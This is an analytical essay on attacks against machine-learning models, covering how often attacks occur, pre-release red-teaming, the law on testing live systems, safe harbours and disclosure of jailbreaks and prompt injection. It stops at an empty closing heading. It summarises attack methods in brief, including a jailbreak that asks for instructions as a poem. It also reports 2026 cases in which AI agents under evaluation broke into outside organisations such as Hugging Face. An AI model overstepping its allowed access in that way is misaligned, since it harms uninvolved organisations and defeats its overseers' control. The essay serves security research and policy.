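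Real robust models do worse under attack than this calculation assumes. The RobustBench leader's accuracy fell to 73.71% under attack. If all errors are equally harmful and attacks make up more than about 1.8% of inputs, this model is a better choice than an ordinary one that is 95% accurate without attacks and always fails under attack. That threshold is low for a spam filter, but it is probably far above the real rate of attacks on a camera that reads road signs.

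### Finding holes and designing systems

Security engineers also object that finding holes one at a time does not make a design secure, an argument associated with the software-security specialist Gary McGraw. A manufacturer could fix its car's misreadings of taped signs one by one and still sell a car that relies on any number its camera detects.

Microsoft's experience supports this view. After the pause in 2002, the company developed the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of practices for preventing and catching flaws while software is being written. Kumar and colleagues report that the number of known vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between the 2000 and 2005 versions of Microsoft's database software. These figures are Microsoft's own, and the number of reported flaws also depends on how hard people look for them.

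Attacks can help improve a design, however. McAfee's drive past the taped sign, for instance, exposed the lack of a plausibility check in the cruise control. Attacks also show when a design doesn't work, as when Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen image defences. Kumar and colleagues themselves want attacks to be part of the development process. In their scheme, developers work out how much damage an attack could do, and an independent red team helps to estimate how likely it is. The objection therefore applies to companies that only fix reported holes.

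### What practitioners report

Surveys of people who build or protect learned models give another view of how common attacks are. Kumar and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations, 18 of them large. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst said adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic" and was more worried about targeted phishing and ordinary malware.

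The study's findings section reports that 22 of 25 organisations lacked the right tools to protect their models, but its introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28. The difference may come from three government bodies that did not answer the question properly. When asked which attack would hurt them most, 10 organisations chose poisoning, two chose adversarial examples, and none chose adversarial examples in the physical world. Kumar and colleagues suggest that none chose physical attacks because none of the organisations made things like cars or drones.

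Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but only five of them described an attack on the learning itself:

- Job applicants flooded a recruitment system with applications to find out what worked.
- Two people reported image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.
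- One person wrote vaguely of systems "being retrained to provide false outputs".
- Employees of a partner company, hired to label training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

The other 19 answers were too vague to classify, or described data breaches and ordinary attacks such as hackers using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Five cases among 139 people is a small number, and the two vehicle cases may not have been attacks. But people can only report attacks they noticed.

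Researchers had studied poisoning for years before the sabotage and were right that training data was a weak point, but they usually assumed an outsider who calculates which training examples to corrupt. The saboteurs were insiders who gave wrong labels because they feared for their jobs.

For a larger survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners who could access their models and data, to measure how many systems researchers' attacks could reach. Outsiders had the access needed for white-box evasion, which requires seeing inside the model, in 4.1% of cases. For evasion without that requirement, the figure was 34.6%.

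Of the respondents, 36.5% allowed no outside queries to their systems, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about another 16% allowed any number. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, yet eight of the eleven black-box attacks in the comparison needed that many. Similarly, most papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, but in practice companies tended to take either a large share of their data from public sources or none.

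Grosse and colleagues concluded that research is often "too generous with the attacker" in what it assumes the attacker knows, although every attack they considered was possible against some of the systems. Gilmer's team argued that research puts too many limits on what the attacker may change. Both can be right, and McAfee's malware experiment had both problems. In its white-box version, the attacker knew the whole model, which few real attackers do, but altered fewer than 10 features, whereas a real malware author can rewrite the entire program.

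The 2023 survey provides little evidence about prompt injection because the researchers did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools like ChatGPT.

### The 2020 forecast and the record

McAfee wrote in February 2020 that there had been "no documented report of model hacking in the wild yet". This was already wrong, because McAfee counted poisoning as model hacking. In 2016, Twitter users had taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations, to produce racist messages. Raff and colleagues describe this as poisoning, though the users needed no algorithm to do it.

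Gilmer and colleagues point out that spammers had been evading filters for decades before researchers studied small perturbations. Some spammers designed image attachments to avoid detection, and film pirates hid films in 360-degree videos to fool YouTube's copyright checks. Not all of this is strictly model hacking, because a misspelled word can also get past a filter with hand-written rules. But spammers were clearly attacking filters before researchers were.

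The forecast was more accurate for computed perturbations, such as those used to alter images. Three years after McAfee's posts, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still says there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection, the software that watches networks for break-ins. It bases this on Apruzzese and colleagues' work, not on a new search.

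Phishing is an intermediate case. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues say that academic studies and analyses of real pages both show that learned detectors can be evaded. Researchers and criminals are therefore exploiting weaknesses in the same products, but this doesn't show that the criminals got their methods from the research.

A catalogue of attacks is useful to defenders, but even a long one doesn't show that adversaries are using the attacks. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues asked researchers to register new attacks on learned models with MITRE, whose catalogue of conventional attacks already included both researchers' work and government operations. A CVE identifier doesn't show that a flaw has been exploited, either. The one for GitLab's prompt-injection flaw shows that an attacker could have read private issues, but it doesn't establish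 that anyone did.

McAfee's posts did not foresee prompt injection. Altering road signs is an unlikely crime on cost grounds, but prompt injection is a likely one because it is cheap, requires no expertise in machine learning and can give access to emails or files worth stealing. Work on perturbations correctly warned that learned models fail when somebody chooses their inputs maliciously, but the warning was too general to help the designer of an email assistant decide what to prevent.

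### Testing before release

Early attacks are most useful when a developer makes them before selling the model, because the design can still change. Kumar and colleagues proposed making such attacks routine. Software companies already run automatic tests each time a programmer changes the code, and the same system could run known attacks on a model and report any that succeed. Free tools for this existed by 2020, including CleverHans, which McAfee had used to disguise its malware samples.

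They also recommended red teams, which were already standard for critical software and required for selling software to the US government, but were still new for learned models. Kumar and colleagues knew of only one company, Facebook, that had set up a red team for AI. Many security analysts saw no need for one because they assumed that popular machine-learning libraries had already been tested against such attacks.

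Some objections to early attacks are weaker when developers test their own products. A developer always has its model's parameters, which outsiders rarely do, so a white-box attack, which uses those parameters, is a realistic test for the developer even if no criminal could carry it out. Such attacks also quickly find errors that an attacker might reach by guessing.

Developers are at a disadvantage before release because they have to move first. Gilmer and colleagues note that once an attacker has settled on a method, a defender can collect examples of it and train a model to resist them. Before release, the developer has no examples and has to guess what attackers will try. A developer who tests only for invisible changes would miss something as simple as a line drawn across a digit.

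## Permission: which systems researchers may attack

A developer that attacks its own model before release doesn't need anyone else's permission. Outside researchers usually need permission, because the model belongs to another company or operates where other people could get hurt. The moral question is whether the people at risk have agreed, the legal question is whether the researcher could be prosecuted or sued, and the answers do not always match.

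### Five targets

The table lists possible targets roughly in order of the risk to other people.

| Target | Who could be harmed | Who has consented | What the test adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model the researcher trained | Hardly anyone | The researcher | Whether an attack can work at all, and why |
| A product the researcher bought | The researcher and anyone nearby | The owner, but not the manufacturer | Whether the attack transfers to a closed model, and what the product then does |
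| A live online service | The operator and its other users | The operator, if its terms allow the test | How the current service behaves, including filters that outsiders cannot copy |
| A public road | Drivers, passengers and pedestrians | At most the people in the test car | How the attack works in ordinary traffic |
| A third party's system, without permission | Its owner and everyone who relies on it | Nobody | Whether that organisation's defences hold |

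The type of attack also matters. Sending an altered picture to an online classifier produces one wrong answer and affects no other customer, but poisoning the classifier's training data could change its answers for everybody.

Researchers can often get the evidence they want from a safer target. Wang's team used an empty parking roof and Harman's team a desert track, so neither exposed other drivers to the attack. Papernot's team attacked only models that it had trained itself on commercial services. But the *MobilBye* drone projected a false speed limit over a city street, where any passing car could have detected it unless the researchers had closed the street.

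### Why test real products?

One reason to attack products in use is that laboratory results can mislead. In tests by Wang's team, the attack with the best published transfer rate failed on every car. Experiments on research models also would not have revealed that some cars store the signs they detect.

This supports testing a car that the researcher has bought, but not testing it on a public road among strangers. Testing there adds information only if traffic affects the result, for example because a lorry blocks the camera's view, and researchers can stage that with their own vehicles.

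Researchers can't buy a commercial chatbot and test it privately, as they could a car. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that researchers need an account to use most prominent models, so the developer decides who can study them. Researchers can run models with published parameters on their own computers, but results from these may not hold for a closed service with its own filters.

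Another reason is that manufacturers may prefer not to look for flaws. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) accuse AI companies of discouraging safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. But companies also have reasons to look, since they can lose customers after a serious failure, and they have access that outsiders lack. OpenAI, for instance, pays outsiders for reports of security flaws through a bug bounty programme.

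Outside tests are useful even if companies test their own models thoroughly. Longpre and colleagues list flaws that outsiders found in released models, including attacks in languages with few speakers online and ways to train away a model's safeguards without detection. Some of the developers had teams testing for such problems before release, so the list is better evidence that in-house teams miss flaws than that companies avoid looking for them.

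### Bystanders

A researcher who fools a car's camera into misreading a speed limit on a public road exposes other people to a risk that they have not agreed to and that nobody else has reviewed. Learner drivers also expose people to a risk they have not agreed to, but society permits this under public rules, such as requiring a supervisor in the car.

Advocates of restraint also doubt that the result justifies the risk of testing on a public road. A dramatic demonstration might persuade a manufacturer to fix a flaw that would otherwise injure many more people, but this benefit looks uncertain, since Tesla left the cars as they were in McAfee's case. To justify the risk, the benefit would also have to depend on using a public road, and a closed road is enough to show that a misread sign can make a car accelerate.

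Researchers therefore have strong reason not to attack systems on public roads, but little reason to avoid attacking a purchased product in an empty place. Live services fall in between. Sending a few hundred strange questions to a chatbot endangers nobody, but the operator has to pay for the computing.

### Whom the tests leave out

Some physical attacks are wearable, such as glasses that defeat face recognition. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2020) examined seven papers on adversarial hats, clothing and eyewear, many of which had attracted press coverage. It excluded attacks on objects such as stop signs.

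Six of the seven papers tested their attacks on one to ten people, and the seventh did not give a number. Four reported nothing about who the people were, and only one reported their race. The researchers often tested on themselves, friends or colleagues. None of the papers discussed how participants consented, and only one discussed possible harm. That paper's attack shone infrared light at a person's face, and the researchers limited the number of volunteers because of the medical risk.

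The US federal rule that researchers must consult an ethics board before experimenting on people mainly covers research that the government funds or regulates. Albert and colleagues state it too broadly, as a requirement on researchers in general. A company's researchers may have no such board. Whatever the law requires, a volunteer should know what will happen to the photographs.

Testing on too few people can also harm those who later rely on the attack. Several members of the team had heard from advocates who wanted to use such techniques in dangerous situations. Suppose a patterned shirt hides all ten of the people who try it. Even if they were a random sample, the shirt could still fail for about a quarter of the population:

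$$1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

This is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. For a single successful wearer, the same calculation gives 95%, so the test provides almost no information about other people. A group of colleagues is also not a random sample. Albert and colleagues recommend varying participants' height, weight and body shape, and including the people who face the most surveillance, among them Black people, transgender people and sex workers.

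The number of people a test needs depends on what the test is meant to show. One success is enough to prove that a detector can be fooled, which may be all its developer needs to know. A protester deciding whether to wear a shirt designed to fool it needs to know how often the shirt fails, and for whom. Albert and colleagues acknowledge that better testing would also help people evading the police, and that inexperienced researchers could harm the groups they are trying to include.

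### Models that people have reason to resist

McAfee's argument assumes that the adversary is a wrongdoer and that repairing a model makes people safer. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) question these assumptions in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, mainly using face recognition as their example. When a government uses face recognition to identify peaceful protesters, the "attacker" may be a protester in a mask, and a researcher who reports that the mask works is helping the government.

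Other attacks can help people hold companies to account. Someone can use membership inference to estimate whether a particular photograph was in a model's training data, then decide whether to sue. Someone refused credit might have to extract information from the lender's model to find out whether it takes race into account. Defences against these attacks can protect private data but can also prevent such investigations.

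Albert and colleagues describe how a contest between a state and protesters might escalate. Protesters cover their faces, and the state improves its recognition of covered faces. The protesters turn to adversarial clothing and then to specially printed glasses, and the state responds with iris scans or by identifying people from how they walk. The protesters end up under more invasive surveillance. The researchers concede that this may sound far-fetched. None of the steps shows that reporting a weakness caused the next one.

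As they also point out, a face-recognition model cannot distinguish a protester from a bank robber, so robbers can also use a weakness left in place for protesters. This makes their concern hard to apply as a general rule against reporting, but it is easier to apply to particular customers. They want vendors to refuse to strengthen systems against attack where human rights are at risk, such as when the buyer is an authoritarian government. They admit that such voluntary measures have had limited success against the spyware trade.

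### The US hacking law

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) applied two of the CFAA's provisions to attacks on learned models. One prohibits obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. The other prohibits intentionally causing damage by knowingly sending code or commands. Violating either provision is a crime, and victims can also sue.

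In 2020, US courts disagreed about when a legitimate user "exceeds authorized access". Under a broad reading, using a computer for a purpose that its owner's terms forbid could be enough. Under a narrow reading, the user had to get past a technical barrier. Kumar and colleagues imagined a paying customer of an online image classifier, with terms of service based on Google's, and reached these conclusions:

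| Attack | Access rule, narrow reading | Access rule, broad reading | Damage rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evading the model with an altered input | No violation | No violation | No violation |
| Copying the model through queries | No violation | Possible | No violation |
| Making the model do an unintended task | No violation | Violation | Violation |
| Poisoning its training data | No violation | Possible | Violation |
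| Exploiting a bug in its software | Violation | Violation | Violation |

Under this analysis, evasion is legal because the attacker only sends a query and receives a wrong answer. It is less clear why making a model do an unintended task, such as counting squares with an image classifier, would count as damage, since that attacker also only sends queries and leaves the model unchanged.

The Supreme Court mostly settled the disagreement in June 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had taken money to search a police database, and the Court ruled six to three that this did not exceed his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. Kumar and colleagues had predicted a narrow reading. However, the Court did not decide whether contracts and policies, as well as technical barriers, can put information off limits. Terms of service may therefore still matter,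 and companies can sue for breach of contract either way.

Kumar and colleagues argued that a narrow reading would improve security. Criminals ignore terms of service, so broad terms mainly deter researchers. A company that cannot rely on its terms has more reason to build real protections.

In 2022, the Justice Department also adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. It defined this as testing, investigating or correcting a flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to promote security or safety. The policy does not stop a company from suing. Musser, Spring and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that most participants in a workshop held by CSET and Stanford saw no need yet to amend hacking laws specifically for attacks on AI.

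### Copyright and locked systems

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress grants temporary exemptions every three years. *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024) includes one for good-faith security research. It covers devices that the researcher acquired lawfully and systems whose owner or operator agrees to the test, but the researcher must design the test to avoid harm. The exemption does not protect researchers from liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

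A researcher could use this exemption to unlock the software in a camera they own, but not to attack an online chatbot without the company's permission. Researchers therefore asked for a new exemption for research on the trustworthiness of generative AI, including its biases and harmful outputs.

The Librarian refused in October 2024, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. The Register's reasons, set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), are better news for researchers than the refusal suggests. She found the research valuable but thought that section 1201 probably did not apply to it:

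- Opening a new account after a ban uses valid login details, so it doesn't break the login system.
- Limits on how fast users can send queries only require them to wait.
- On the evidence presented, the system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt.

She also worried that granting an exemption would imply that similar activities without one were illegal. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told reporters that the refusal was not a judgement on the research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

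The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, disagreed on one point. It thought using a jailbreak to obtain a model's hidden instructions could count as bypassing an access control. The Register's opinion does not bind courts, so a researcher who extracts instructions this way still takes some legal risk.

The Register considered companies' control over their own services the main obstacle. MasterKey, a jailbreaking study, left Baidu's Ernie chatbot out of its main experiment partly because repeated attempts led to suspended accounts. Midjourney, an image generator, repeatedly banned a researcher who was studying whether it reproduced copyrighted pictures. He opened two more accounts and finished the project, but did not get his subscription fees back. An exemption from copyright law would not have prevented the suspensions or the bans.

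### British law

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer with intent to access programs or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Consent has to cover access "of the kind in question". In 1999, the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that an American Express employee was not authorised to open customers' accounts that her employer had not assigned to her, even though her computer let her open them.

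So in Britain, a limit on access can count even if no technical barrier enforces it. *Van Buren* left that question open in the United States. Another offence covers unauthorised acts intended to impair a program or make data less reliable, and would probably apply to poisoning. The Act as passed has no defence for good-faith research, so a researcher has good reason to get the operator's written consent before testing a live service.

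### Safe harbours

A company can remove much of the legal uncertainty by promising not to act against researchers who follow its rules. Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers for two such promises. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed the company's rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, because losing access would stop their research even without a lawsuit.

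Companies reasonably worry that criminals would pose as researchers. To address this, the proposal would let trusted universities or nonprofits approve researchers' accounts, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Appeals seem easier to open to everyone, because a university may favour people it already knows. Longpre and colleagues criticised companies' own access programmes for the same kind of favouritism.

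Of seven developers examined in early 2024, four had partial legal safe harbours and three had none. Some of these safe harbours covered only security research and applied at the company's sole discretion. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for better protection.

Some companies have since published broader policies. IBM (2025) issued a safe harbour for good-faith security research. Its definition of such research closely follows the Justice Department's and explicitly includes avoiding harm to IBM. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research that organisations can adopt. CyberScoop reports that it also covers research on unintended behaviour and outputs, which a policy limited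 to security flaws might exclude. HackerOne has a commercial interest in more testing, and its framework protects researchers only if the organisation they are testing has adopted it.

An organisation that offers a safe harbour also cannot consent on behalf of anyone else. A carmaker could promise not to sue a researcher who tests its cameras, but it could not accept the risk on a pedestrian's behalf.

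### Tests that reached other organisations

In 2026, several security evaluations of AI models harmed organisations that had no part in them. In July, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the model evaluator METR, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July.

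Anthropic had similar failures. Three of its models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

In these cases the models attacked other computer systems, so the cases are not model hacking. They matter for permission because the companies were testing their own models, normally the safest choice, and still harmed third parties who had not agreed to it. The risk of a test depends on everything the model can reach, not just the target the testers chose. The law is also unclear here, because both CFAA provisions require intent and the companies apparently did not intend their models to attack outsiders.

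By October 2026, 420 scientists had signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Giovanni Apruzzese, who had studied how real attackers behave. The letter says that the incidents can be seen as evidence of the need for more predictable models or as lapses in standard security practice, and concludes that both the models and their containment must improve. It makes three recommendations:

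1. Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should immediately adopt strong containment, and should initially keep such models disconnected from the internet.
2. An international body should set standards for safely giving models more access, and keep a record of containment failures.
3. Organisations should have to report security incidents involving such failures to that body, which would eventually make them public.

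Disconnecting a model from the internet protects outsiders even if it behaves unpredictably, provided the isolation works. It also makes the test less realistic, because testers cannot see what the model would do online. They can build imitation websites and company networks inside the isolated system, but a model may behave differently there. The letter accepts that some models will need internet access and calls finding the right balance "a significant challenge".

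## Disclosure: what to publish, and when

A researcher who finds a weakness in someone else's model has to decide whom to tell and when. With ordinary software, researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, telling the maker privately and publishing after an agreed delay. McAfee did this with Tesla and Mobileye.

### Why software researchers wait 90 days

Delaying publication gives the maker time to write a patch and get it to users before attackers learn about the flaw. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) traces the practice back about 30 years. US civilian agencies must now have a disclosure policy, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to have a disclosure process.

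Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made the 90-day limit popular. Google Project Zero (2019) explains that its researchers had previously let makers choose the publication date for more than a decade. Many repairs took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. Of the 2,131 flaws handled under the deadline by July 2025, makers fixed all but 95 before publication. These figures are the team's own, and other things changed over the same years, but the figures are consistent with a deadline speeding up repairs.

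Project Zero published the other 95 without a patch. It argues that this hardly helps attackers, because its reports usually describe only one of several flaws that an attacker would have to combine. It says anyone able to find the rest could probably have managed without the report. But it accepts that some attackers wait for published flaws that need little further work. Many attacks on models also need little work once published. A jailbreak may be a paragraph that anyone can copy, and extending the middle bar of a 3 takes only a strip of tape.

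### When there is nothing to wait for

A fixed delay makes sense if somebody can repair the flaw and get the repair to users in that time. CSET found that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix them only partly and make the model more expensive or less accurate. According to Cattell and colleagues, a developer may have to retrain a model, redesign it or redefine its purpose.

It can also be unclear whether there is anything to report. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some emails, so reporting one missed email is of little use, but an easy method for getting any email through is worth reporting. Cattell and colleagues propose that developers state what each model is for and what it should not do. A "flaw" would then be unexpected behaviour outside those limits, and an independent panel would settle disputes.

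No single maker can repair a weakness common to many products. CERT/CC notified nobody about the weakness in gradient descent. If a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on four companies' chatbots and tells only one of them, the other three stay exposed. *Position: Mind the Gap* (2024) lists the ownership of a vulnerability as an unresolved problem and predicts that attempts to adapt existing reporting processes to AI will fail.

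Dempsey (2021), in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, argues instead that existing disclosure programmes should cover models because models are software, and that policies should make this explicit in the short run. He worries that treating AI separately would leave it outside security rules. He is right about receiving reports, since every developer needs somebody to read them, whatever the flaw. But a repair deadline is harder to justify when nobody knows how to make the repair.

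### Publishing a weakness that nobody can repair

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publication helps attackers more than defenders. They were concerned with people misusing AI research, for example to generate fake news, but their framework also applies to attacks on models because both sides can use a report of a weakness.

They argue that publication helps attackers most if they can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. It helps defenders if an effective solution exists and can reach the people at risk. Software patches often meet both conditions, but the fix for master keys did not. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, building by building, and locksmiths accused him of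 being irresponsible.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on a repair. Suppose attackers who learn nothing from publication do harm at a steady rate $h$ for the $T$ months that a weakness stays open. Publication multiplies the rate by $k$, which combines the effects of more attacks and of fewer people being exposed, and changes the time to $T'$. Total harm falls if

$$k\,h\,T' < h\,T, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \frac{T'}{T} < \frac{1}{k}$$

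If publication triples the rate and the weakness would otherwise have stayed open for a year, a repair has to arrive within four months for publication to reduce harm. If nobody can repair the weakness, $T' = T$, and publication reduces harm only if $k$ is below 1.

Supporters of publication argue that attackers would learn of the weakness anyway, which would make $k$ about 1. They can point to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that attackers differ in ability, and a government may be able to repeat research that a petty criminal can't. They also reject the excuse that somebody else will publish soon, and say researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do.

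For road signs, $k$ is probably close to 1 for a different reason, since an attacker could always have easily put up a fake sign instead of using McAfee's tape. An easy jailbreak that gives detailed help with a weapon is much more dangerous to publish, because many people who want that help have no other way to get it.

Supporters say users also need a warning, and a good one can push $k$ below 1. If publication triples the number of attacks per exposed person but three quarters of users stop relying on the product, the total falls by a quarter. A Tesla owner could stop using the feature that sets the cruise control from road signs, and a company could deny its AI assistant access to email. But some people at risk can't act on a warning, such as pedestrians near vulnerable cars. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. Recognising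 people by their voices is useful, and people can't easily stop doing it.

The third argument is that public pressure shortens $T'$ by producing repairs. Project Zero's record supports this for software. The evidence is much weaker for learned models. Tesla did not repair its existing cars even though McAfee's finding made the news around the world. Pressure can't produce a repair that nobody knows how to make, but it might still get a manufacturer to add a plausibility check or leave a feature out of its next car.

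Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They left out the other benefits of open research, including scrutiny of AI companies. Their conclusion is a good reason not to assume the customs of software security will work for models, but it doesn't justify keeping every unrepaired weakness secret.

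### Leaving out the working attack

Researchers can also publish only part of what they know, such as reporting that a camera misreads signs altered with stickers but withholding the program that designs the stickers. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that code mainly helps less capable attackers, since experts can rebuild it from a detailed paper. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, also recommends withholding details that would enable misuse or spoil a test.

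Project Zero has tried announcing even less. Willis (2025), a member of the team, described a trial of this approach. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish the names of the product and its maker, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Outsiders would know that a repair was due and could ask about it. This works less well for a weakness common to all language models, because people learn almost nothing new from a product's name.

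Withholding code makes it harder for honest researchers to check a result. Wang's team had to rebuild three sign-hiding attacks to show how rarely they work on commercial cars. Without this work, manufacturers might have kept relying on the much higher success rates in the original papers.

Partial publication is also harder for jailbreaks than for stickers. A reader who knows that stickers can fool a camera still has to compute a pattern that works. But if a chatbot could be jailbroken by asking for the instructions as a poem, anyone who read that description could use the attack immediately. A researcher may then have to choose between describing the method vaguely and waiting until developers have blocked it.

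### A definition that depends on a fix

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, is written for AI systems. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that evaluates such systems, divides what it finds into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability has to be reproducible and meet three conditions:

1. It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
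2. Malicious people could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term.
3. A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce generally tells the developer about these first and publishes within 60 days. It will agree to wait longer if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. Behavioural flaws include most problems with models' behaviour and safeguards, such as flattery, deception and manipulation. For these, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice and whether to publish.

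Indirect prompt injection is a severe weakness that language models share and nobody can completely fix. It meets the first two conditions but not the third, so it isn't a security vulnerability under this definition, although most security engineers would call it one. CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability doesn't require that a fix exist, and neither do the rules for CVE identifiers.

The third condition is sensible because waiting 60 days for an impossible repair protects nobody. But the clause about telling other affected developers covers only security vulnerabilities, so the condition also excludes weaknesses that nobody can fix from that clause, even though they probably affect more developers than weaknesses that a single company can patch.

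The lack of a fix is a reason to publish at once, since the developer has no use for the delay. But it can also be a reason never to publish the details, because Transluce makes an exception for information that would mainly help attackers, especially where nobody can patch the system. The policy leaves the choice to Transluce's judgement. That may be unavoidable, but it means developers can't predict the decision from the definition.

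How hard a jailbreak is to fix depends on what counts as a fix. Transluce lists universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, as possible security vulnerabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Google says such fixes need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Both could be right if Barton-Cooper and Gleave mean blocking one method and Google means making the model resistant to jailbreaks in general.

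A better third condition would be that the developer could reduce the harm during the delay, even without removing the weakness. Prompt injection would often meet this condition. For example, the maker of an email assistant could use 60 days to restrict what the assistant may send. A public warning that language models in general are vulnerable to prompt injection would not need a delay, since that weakness is already well known.

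Transluce wrote its policy to comply with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent organisations that test AI systems. According to Transluce, requirement 5.4 is that evaluators publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they discover. If that is all it requires, two evaluators could both comply while one waits 30 days to disclose and the other waits a year. Transluce hosted the Forum's launch, as its event page *AI Evaluator Forum* shows, so it is not a neutral source on the standard.

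### Telling several developers

Developers accept different kinds of vulnerability report. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that they differ significantly in whether they acknowledge AI-specific vulnerabilities. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

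OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and participants must first sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars them from revealing even resolved jailbreaks without consent, and it is unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may tell the other companies. Anthropic also has an unpaid programme for cyberattack jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 that requires no such agreement and lets researchers notify other developers. A company can therefore accept reports of dangerous jailbreaks without permanently barring researchers from discussing them.

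In 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute broadly welcomed bounties and disclosure programmes for safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports their advice to define the scope clearly, deal with weaknesses found internally before launching the programme, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work and that a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. They left open how to handle attacks that transfer between models.

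Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports of such attacks, judge their severity by a common standard, notify every affected developer at once and set a limited delay before publication. They also want non-disclosure agreements to let researchers describe their work in general terms after the delay. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he knows the problem firsthand but also has an interest in how companies treat testers.

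A first version of such a system may already exist. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports into CERT/CC's existing process. The tool still depends on developers choosing to respond.

A clearinghouse would have to tell more people, which makes secrets harder to keep. If 20 organisations each had a 2% chance of leaking a report, independently of one another, the chance of at least one leak would be

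$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

Google Project Zero usually refuses to share reports with third parties because it has seen sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. When a weakness affects several developers' models, a clearinghouse could send the full attack only to those developers and give everyone else a general warning.

### The 2026 dispute over the 90-day delay

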